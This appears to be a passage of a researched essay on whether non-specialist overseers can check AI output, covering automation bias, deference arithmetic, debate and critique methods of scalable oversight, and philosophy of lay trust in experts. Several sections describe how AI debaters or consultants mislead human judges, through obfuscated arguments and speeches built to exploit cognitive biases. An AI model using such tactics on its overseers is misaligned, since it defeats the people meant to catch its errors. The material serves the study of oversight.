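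A stricter measure counts only the cases in which someone has the right answer, sees the computer's advice and switches to a wrong one. Goddard found four studies that reported this, and it happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In one study, 6% of cases went from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

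Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure for recent AI in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but it led them to change a right assessment to a wrong one about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

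Seven per cent is small compared with the effect in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

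Part of the difference comes from how reversals are counted. The 20% is a share of only the cases with wrong advice, while reversals as a share of all cases depend on how often the advice is wrong. If a system errs once in ten cases, even people who always follow it can't switch from a right answer to a wrong one in more than 10% of all cases. The reversal rate across all cases can therefore be low even when people hardly ever resist bad advice. It is also a poor measure for non-specialist overseers, who often have no right answer to abandon.

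### An overseer with nothing to add

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A lay overseer who works through the same questions independently is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 questions will on average turn out like this:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 54 | 36 |
| **System wrong** | 6 | 4 |

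The overseer and the system disagree on 42 questions, and the system is right on 36 of those. If the overseer overrides the system every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Overriding a random quarter of the disagreements still lowers it to 82.5%. Accuracy is highest when the overseer accepts all of the system's answers, which gives the same result as having no overseer.

It hardly matters whether the overseer's mistakes are related to the system's. Suppose the system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the overseer answers 60 correctly. Even if the overseer is right on all ten questions that the system gets wrong, the overseer is wrong on 40 of the other 90, so the system is still right in 40 of their 50 disagreements.

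The overseer in this example has compared two sources and trusted the better one, which is neither lazy nor gullible. Recchia's participants would also have done better by never overriding the model. Warning such people about automation bias could do harm if it encourages them to override the model more often without helping them choose when.

Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so they could have caught the aid's errors by looking at them, and a designer could have made the gauges harder to ignore. A councillor who is given a wrong staff count and has no staffing data has nothing comparable to check it against.

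The argument assumes that the overseer is equally unsure about every question. An overseer who averages 60% may still know some of them well, roughly like a Tromsø parent who knows one school and the road to it. Suppose the overseer is right 96% of the time on 20 questions and 51% of the time on the other 80, which averages 60%, while the system is right 90% of the time on both groups. By overriding the system only on those 20, the overseer raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91.2%.

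The gain is small, and it disappears if the overseer can't tell which 20 questions they are. The apparent difficulty of a question doesn't show where the system is weak, either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. An overseer who checks only the parts that look hard may therefore miss errors in the parts that look easy.

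The case for always deferring also assumes that every mistake is equally bad. Suppose the overseer can reject an answer and send it to an expert, and ignore the time this takes. The 42 disagreements contain six wrong answers and 36 right ones. Rejecting them is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The 58 agreements contain four wrong answers and 54 right ones, so rejecting those too is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 13.5 times as much harm.

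If the ratio is below six, the institution should accept everything, and if it is above 13.5, it should send everything to the expert. The overseer's weak opinion should decide between these options only when the ratio is between six and 13.5. If the system improves to 99% accuracy, the lower threshold rises from six to 66.

### People who distrust the machine

People can also reject a machine's recommendation in favour of their own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

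In experiments on advice in general, people are also rather reluctant to change their estimates. Researchers ask for an estimate, show the participant someone else's, and measure how far the participant moves towards it. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move only about 30% of the way on average, though moving halfway would generally be sensible if the advice is well intentioned and independent. But general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved 54% of the way, and the pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own.

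These findings suggest that people don't simply defer to machines, but they don't show that lay checks work. An overseer who resists advice benefits too little from good advice and may still be swayed by bad advice. Rejecting outputs helps only if most of the rejected outputs are wrong, and people may reject outputs for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024), a law article, describes research on "selective adherence", in which decision-makers follow an algorithm when its predictions match their stereotypes. However, Kahn and colleagues found that American military cadets had better calibrated trust in an algorithm than comparable members of the public, so training may help.

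The strength of automation bias also depends on what people see on the screen. Goddard cites experiments in which people relied on an aid more appropriately when it showed an updated confidence level with each piece of advice. Another experiment Goddard cites suggested that an imperfect aid misleads people less when it describes the situation than when it recommends an action. Wrong advice was more likely to change people's decisions when it was displayed prominently. In one study of computer-aided scan reading, researchers found no automation bias, mostly because the computer's false alarms looked different from people's own and were easy to dismiss. Errors in AI-written text are harder to recognize. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods.

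Making people answerable for their decisions has mixed results. In two studies that Goddard reviewed, it made them more vigilant. In a study of pilots by Mosier's team, it made no difference, though pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case telling a careless pilot to take responsibility would achieve little. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that attempts to counter the bias have had little success so far.

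Lyell and Coiera complain that few studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, and studies still measure it in different ways. Evidence from working institutions is harder to get than evidence from experiments. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to judge how well current practices for managing AI risks work, because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking. A council that adds a lay sign-off to its AI-assisted reports will probably not learn how many errors the sign-off catches unless it tests the signers with some known errors.

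## The case that lay judges succeed with structured help

An overseer whose own opinion adds little can still be useful if somebody else looks for the errors, as the university staff did in Tromsø. Scalable oversight applies the same division of labour to machines. One AI system gives an answer, another criticises it, and a person who could have done neither decides whether the criticism is sound. If this works, a weak judge can supervise a much stronger system, because they only have to recognise an error that has already been pointed out. A good critic would also get round the arithmetic that favours deference, by giving the overseer a reason to doubt one particular answer.

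### How a debate works

The best-known version comes from three researchers at OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. A debate goes as follows:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.

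Training rewards each system for winning, so one system's gain is the other's loss.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has changed sides twice without needing to know anything about passports beforehand. The systems could also have discussed beaches and summer temperatures, but a good debater sticks to the one line of argument that decides the matter. This keeps the debate short even when a full analysis would be very long.

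The method depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes it, and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether the premise holds in a given setting.

In theory, debate can work for far more problems than those that have certificates. Suppose one system claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are actually 78,498. It must then say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If the two counts add up to 78,500, at least one of them is false, and the opponent picks out a false one. The first system then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has then caught the error with 20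 additions and one simple test.

With a perfect judge and perfect debaters, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably much larger. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes. They may cling to beliefs they held before the debate or fail to follow the argument. Under the rules, a debater who makes one moving point and one misleading point should lose once the opponent exposes the misleading one, but this is an unnatural way to judge, and a judge may still be thinking about the moving point.

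Their own experiment used a computer program as the judge. The program had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With the debate, the judge picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could make that choice harder by picking the most convincing wrong digit.

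The debaters in this experiment could see more of the picture than the judge but were no better at reading digits. Irving and colleagues recommended using this gap in information in place of a gap in ability for early research, because AI systems that could out-think people were still rare in 2018. This approach shaped many later experiments.

### When nobody can find the false step

The dishonest system loses in the prime-counting example because the honest system can count the primes in each half and always identify the false figure. In an ordinary-language argument, the honest system may be unable to locate the error. Suppose a dishonest system presents an argument with 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither system can identify the wrong one. The honest system may be able to determine that the conclusion is false, but it still has to choose a step for the judge to examine,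 and it has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the wrong step in the argument. The judge will probably examine a sound step and conclude that the objection has failed.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that the honest side can then only guess. In that case, the premise about lies fails even though the judge has made no mistake.

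One defence is to let a debater win only by giving positive proof. This resembles Leike's rule of throwing out answers that come without evidence, and has a similar drawback. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, points out that this defence makes debate less powerful, since a debater's failure to refute a claim no longer counts as evidence for it. Theorists have also designed forms of debate that should make obfuscated arguments less threatening, but they have not yet shown that people can judge these debates. A council that used debate would face the problem of obfuscated arguments whenever a report survived because its critics could not say exactly where it went wrong.

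### A single adviser and a single critic

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In most experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time.

Institutions normally face a different situation, open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway. A judge who always believes the AI is then as accurate as the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a method can easily beat assigned consultancy and still be much less accurate than always believing the AI.

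In consultancy, the consultant argues without an opponent. Khan and colleagues (2024), whose results Recchia and colleagues summarise, found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. This made the judges less accurate, because the consultants were wrong half of the time.

A simpler form of help is an AI-written critique, in which one system lists the faults in another's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in computer code written by AI (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). Saunders's team also found that larger models' answers were harder to criticise, but that the models were better critics. AI critics sometimes invent problems, so a reader who trusts every criticism will catch more errors but also reject more good work. The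 critiques therefore need checking too.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether critics help AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's hit rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false alarm rate roughly unchanged. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the objection instead of repeating it. Later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. If people respond similarly, a council could get most of the benefit of a debate from a single critique of a report, provided councillors then check the critic's objections.

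### The first experiments with people

To test whether non-specialists can supervise an AI, researchers need questions that are too hard for the participants but have known answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants may use the AI but get no help from the experts, whose knowledge is used only to mark the answers.

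Ten people took part, five on each of two tasks with four-option questions. One task used exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. The other used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Participants in both tasks could chat with an Anthropic model as they liked.

| | People alone | Model alone (best method) | People with the model |
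|---|---|---|---|
| **Exam questions** | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| **Story questions** | 49% | 67% | 77% |

These participants beat the deference baseline by about ten points, which Recchia's participants did not do. But the averages cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group who had outperformed the model without help, because the design requires people who know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which let them learn when to trust the model. That probably mattered little, since accuracy hardly rose between the first and second halves of the work, but real overseers seldom get such feedback.

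The participants thought questioning the model had helped. They asked it for separate facts before asking for an answer, or restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a simpler explanation for at least some of the gain on the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and in a second set of data from the same researchers the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Hard questions also tend to produce long conversations, so the figures don't show that questioning the model was useless. But people could beat the model in this way without catching any of its errors on subjects they didn't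 know, and their advantage would shrink as models came to know more. On the story questions, conversations weren't shorter before right answers, so people may have contributed something else there, such as careful reading.

### Hiding the text from the judge

In an early test of debate, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people judge debates of one or two turns about similar stories. The judges could briefly read part of each story, and the debates didn't make them more accurate.

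Michael and colleagues let the debaters read and quote from the story but showed the judge only their arguments and quotations. The judge could question the debaters between turns and decide when to stop. Judges did better with a debate than with a consultant under these conditions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael list three differences that might explain why this experiment succeeded where the earlier one failed: the debates were longer, the judges couldn't read the story at all, and they could ask questions.

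Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judges, and used AI systems as the debaters. Debate again helped human judges. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a consultant was more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence that lies are harder to defend than the truth, because extra skill at arguing helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

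These results are harder to apply elsewhere because the story was hidden from the judges. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine, so judges may have done better because they received new evidence, not because they weighed arguments better. Later experiments with AI judges also suggest this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that when the judge had access to everything the debaters had, debate did not significantly beat asking the judge directly.

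Both situations occur in a council. The Wellington councillors who had no staffing data were like judges who can't read the story. A debater could have shown them the rows in which the same post appeared twice, and they would have understood. Councillors who had the data but couldn't tell whether staff per thousand households was a sensible way to compare councils would have lacked understanding instead of evidence, and we can't infer much from the hidden-story experiments about whether debate would have helped them. A council would also need some guarantee that the quotations were genuine, which they were not in Tromsø.

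### Help with an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested lay judges in conditions closer to ordinary work, where people know the AI's answer and know that the AI is usually right. In their first study, 192 people scored 71% and the model scored 75%. Half of the participants received extra help: before questioning the model, they read an argument it had written for each of the two possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

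Participants who read both arguments had a final accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither group beat the model. Reading both arguments improved accuracy only on the questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm the result, but it makes sense because someone who has read a decent case for the other answer is less likely to accept the AI's answer automatically. However, these participants also became less confident in a model that was usually right, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

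The second study ruled out several possible explanations for the poor results. The 106 participants were freelancers who had already done a trial task carefully. Each earned at least $840 for answering 48 questions over several weeks, on much the same subjects as in the first study. For each question, participants gave a first opinion, read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer.

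People given a list of suggested questions were right 73% of the time, and people without one were right 74% of the time. Each participant was asked to do up to 16 hours of research, but on average they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. They may have caught some errors, but they also abandoned enough good answers to offset any gain. The lists may have been poor, since experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

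More worryingly, doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks three statements and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more, even though the mistake is in a fourth. In the same way, the councillor with 20 citations could check a dozen, find no errors, and end up trusting a bad brief more.

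The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for every right answer, but the problem remained. Ten other people, recruited separately, did the same task by searching the web without seeing GPT-4's answers, and averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer does harm, but the range of their scores suggests that choosing the right overseer may matter more than giving everyone a list.

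Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have known it already. Two research teams therefore recorded what people believed beforehand. Rahman and colleagues (2025) grouped people by whether they held mainstream or sceptical views, then had them judge AI debates about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate made their judgments more accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and the 3D printing of organs, on which people were likely to have weaker opinions.

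Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five versions of the experiment. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers aimed for about equal numbers of people starting with the true and the false belief, and randomly dropped members of a group that was too large. Without this balance, a group that mostly knew the subject already could have scored well whatever the debate contained. The balance also let the researchers count how many people a debate led away from the truth.

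Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research and then gave up. Next they read three rounds of debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. A separate group questioned a single AI consultant, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

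| | Right at first | Right at the end | Went from wrong to right | Went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate (92 people)** | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| **Consultancy (80 people)** | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

Debate raised accuracy by a statistically significant 16 points, but consultancy did not help. As the last two columns show, the consultant changed many people's minds but was as good at talking them out of right answers as out of wrong ones. Debate corrected about a third of the people who started out wrong and misled only about a tenth of those who started out right. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did, even though their accuracy fell slightly.

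This is good evidence that debate can move lay judges towards the truth, but it doesn't make them reliable. After reading the debate, 39 of the 92 judges (42%) were still wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The group is small enough that a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 68% would fit the result, so the judges may have ended up no better than chance. The significant finding is that they improved from a starting accuracy below 50%. Among those who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement.

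Asking an AI directly would have worked much better. Carro and colleagues gave five commercial AI models the same choices without a debate, and the models picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust an AI's direct answer. Still, on questions like these, an institution would be much less accurate if it used a lay judge and a debate instead of deferring to an AI.

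Another version of the experiment tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to a related question. Participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because the final score is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main version. But the experiment was too small to settle this, since the difference between the two versions could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. A council should therefore not assume that hearing a debate about one part of a report prepares its members to judge the rest.

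Combining several judges' answers helped a little. After the experiment, the researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their answers as votes. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Most of this improvement came from the debate, since individuals in the same experiments were right between 54% and 63% of the time after reading one. Voting before the debate didn't help because most of the voters were wrong. Discussing the question in groups after the debate didn't help either, with accuracy going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

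Confidence may be more useful for deciding which cases to send to a specialist. After a debate, only about a quarter of judges said they were at least 85% confident, and 75% of those judges were right. An institution could accept their verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, but one in four of the verdicts it accepted would still be wrong.

### Winning on style

The debaters in these experiments were trying to persuade, but nobody had designed their speeches to exploit particular weaknesses in human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) designed speeches to do this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story the judges had not read. In most of the debates, they changed how one side presented its case but gave it no evidence from outside the story.

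The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. This may overstate the usual effect, because the researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But they did not tailor the arguments to individual judges, as a capable system might, so the effect could also be larger. It is uncertain whether systems would learn such tricks on their own when training rewards them for winning.

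Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and the honest side spoke first in the same two throughout. Those two stories may have been easier.

The 30% of judges who correctly identified the altered side were less swayed by the presentation, choosing that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence, rather than motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that directs them to the evidence behind each argument. This would be easy to try, but the people who wrote about physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with, so a checklist might not make the others as accurate.

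## The case that lay overseers should judge sources and values

Even with a debate, a critique or a list of things to look up, the overseer must still decide who is right about the substance. Under the fourth view, specialists decide that, and the lay overseer judges only whether the work comes from a trustworthy source and serves the right ends. Philosophers developed both parts of this view long before it was applied to AI.

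### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Scientists can judge a colleague partly by whether the colleague's answers match their own, but laypeople have no answers they trust enough to compare. Goldman suggests five other kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

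A councillor faces much the same problem when a union official disputes an AI-written report. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) favours defining a source as an authority for a particular person if it is much better placed than that person to answer questions in some field, and the person correctly believes that it can and will help. An AI system could then be an authority for the councillor but not for a professor of education. But the councillor needs some reason to believe that the system can and will help, and not all the kinds of evidence Goldman describes are available for an AI system.

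A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can do this without knowing more. Chatbots reply to almost anything within seconds in fluent prose, so their speed and polish are not evidence that they know more. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displaying a model's step-by-step reasoning encourages people to see it as more knowledgeable and to defer to it. If so, a longer argument can increase trust without being any easier to check.

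The value of other experts' agreement as evidence depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

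Suppose two AI models each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. How much their agreement is worth depends on how many errors they share:

| | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors are unrelated** | 81 | 1 | 98.8% |
| **Models share half their errors** | 85 | 5 | 94.4% |
| **One model copies the other** | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If the models share half their errors, their agreement cuts the risk of a wrong answer from 10% to about 6%. If their errors were unrelated, it would cut the risk to about 1%.

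Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large set of test results and 60% in another, both roughly double the baseline rate or more. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so agreement between models may become less informative as they improve.

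*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Using models from different families or varying the prompts did not remove the shared errors. Asking several models is still better than asking one, but a second opinion is worth more if it draws on separate evidence, as in Goldman's example of scientists who run separate experiments. In Wellington, that would mean recounting the staff from the payroll rather than having another model read Deloitte's report.

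Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a degree means that established experts were satisfied with someone's methods and knowledge. Credentials are easy to look up, and jurors in simulated trials use them too. AI systems have exam scores instead. We can usually trust a person who passes a law exam not to invent a legal case, even though the exam doesn't test for this. That inference is unsafe for AI systems because their abilities are so uneven. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the particular instances where it is unreliable.

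Interests are often easier for a layperson to investigate. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system earns no salary, but its developer and the person who wrote the prompt have interests. A councillor can ask who commissioned a report and what instructions the model received, and may know more than any outside specialist about who wanted which school closed. A bias that most models share would be harder to spot, as Goldman says of biases that affect a whole research field.

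Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Few people in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. In the same way, a person who can't repair an air conditioner can see that it works again.

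Researchers can put the same thousand questions to an AI system and publish the score, which they can seldom do with a human consultant. But a council needs a record of the same version doing the same kind of work, and needs to find out which outputs were right. Suppose it receives one AI-assisted report a month and eventually learns whether each was sound. If 5% of such reports are wrong, there is a 54% chance that the first 12 will all be sound. The council would need 59 sound reports in a row, almost five years' worth, to rule out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Some questions, such as whether closing a school was wise, may never get a clear answer.

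### Judging whom to believe

Goldman reaches a mixed conclusion, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Policy in a modern democracy has to rest on research that most citizens can't assess. Anderson argues that they don't have to, as long as they can judge which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree.

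To be trustworthy, a scientist must have expertise, be honest and respond to criticism from other experts. Anderson ranks expertise on an eight-step scale from laypeople to the leaders of a field, with scientists from unrelated fields near the bottom. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and repeatedly citing research that doesn't support one's claims. Someone who keeps making a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation shows what Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. In Anderson's example, an opponent of evolution says no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the opponent repeats the claim. A listener who has never heard of these fossils can still see that the opponent hasn't replied.

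Anderson tests these criteria on climate change, imagining a citizen with a high-school education and a web browser. At the time, a Google search for "global warming" led to a Wikipedia article, and from there to a survey of published climate papers. Three-quarters of the papers accepted that humans were warming the planet, a quarter took no position and none rejected it. Yet American public opinion differed sharply from the scientists' view. Anderson blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings threaten their values. The example shows that laypeople can find the evidence they need, but many won't use it.

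These criteria work better on the people and sources behind an AI-written report than on the AI system itself. The Tromsø report would have failed the honesty test as soon as somebody looked up its references. But a chatbot that apologises and changes its answer when challenged avoids dialogic irrationality whether its original answer was right or wrong. Consensus is useful only for questions that many researchers have studied. Experts may agree about how school size affects learning, but no body of research settles which eight schools Tromsø should close. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until experts agree, but a council with a budget to pass may be unable to wait.

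### Citizens choose the ends

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) proposes that citizens choose society's aims and decide what to give up when the aims conflict, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he explains that this division of labour should leave citizens "in the driver's seat" without demanding more time than people with jobs and families can spare. An AI system that analyses school closures would have the experts' role, and the councillors would act for the citizens.

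Experts don't get to choose the aims because people disagree deeply about values and share no public standard for deciding who is a moral expert. Any official ranking of people's moral judgment would favour some people's interests over others'. Anderson likewise says that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgments that enter their work.

Christiano at first thought it was enough for experts to pursue the citizens' aims, even if citizens couldn't tell whether the experts were doing so. A critic, Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded Christiano that citizens also need reasonable grounds for confidence. They can get these from "alarm bells", because rival parties and other experts have reasons to expose seriously deficient work. In Tromsø, university staff raised the alarm in time to stop the vote. This wouldn't have worked if the municipality had kept the document confidential.

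For a lay overseer of AI to work in this way, several things must be true:

1. The public is as entitled as any expert to choose the aims.
2. The overseer can state the aims and trade-offs precisely enough for others to follow.
3. Somebody competent checks whether the analysis serves those aims.
4. The overseer hears about serious failures in time to act.
5. The technical work doesn't itself settle questions of value.

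The third condition is easy to overlook. If councillors stop checking for technical errors because specialists are supposed to do it, and the specialists rely on the AI, then no person is checking for those errors.

### Values inside the analysis

Philosophers dispute the last condition most. Suppose a council must close either a town school or a village school. Closing the town school would add five minutes to the journeys of 200 children, and closing the village school would add 40 minutes to the journeys of 20. Closing the village school would minimise total travel time, because it adds 800 minutes instead of 1,000. Closing the town school would minimise the largest increase for any child. The arithmetic can be correct either way, but whoever chose the measure has decided whether a large burden on a few children matters more than a small burden on many. If the councillors read only that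 the model "optimised travel time", they may not realise that there was a choice to make.

Anderson accepts that values can legitimately influence how scientists construct and assess theories, especially in applied work, and argues that ordinary people may criticise a theory for incorporating bad ones. Douglas, in *Science, Values, and Citizens*, describes science as a continuing process of gathering and contesting evidence rather than a store of facts. If that is right, citizens can't simply choose their aims and then collect neutral facts from the experts.

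People's aims also depend on what they know. Christiano, in a different argument, points out that even people committed to equality could once have tolerated sexual talk at work because they didn't understand that it intimidated women. It took decades to develop the idea of sexual harassment and gather evidence of its effects. Councillors who set their aims before anyone has studied the consequences may later find they chose badly.

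Defenders of the division can reply that the boundary only has to be good enough to use. A council could require every report to list the choices that affected its recommendation and show what would happen under the alternatives. AI can do the extra calculations quickly, and councillors who see both school results side by side need no training in statistics to choose between them. Christiano also says that experts' research must respond to the variety of interests in society. But an analyst makes hundreds of small choices, and it takes expertise to know which of them matter. For example, someone must notice that treating every "project" role as a duplicate changes the size of a staffing cut. Councillors can judge the value choices that a report discloses, but they still need a specialist to find the ones it leaves out.

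### Blame without control

An overseer who sensibly judges only sources and values may still take the blame when the analysis turns out to be wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. That person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

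Elish's main examples come from industries with trained operators. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because other readings misled them. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that automatic braking had been disabled.

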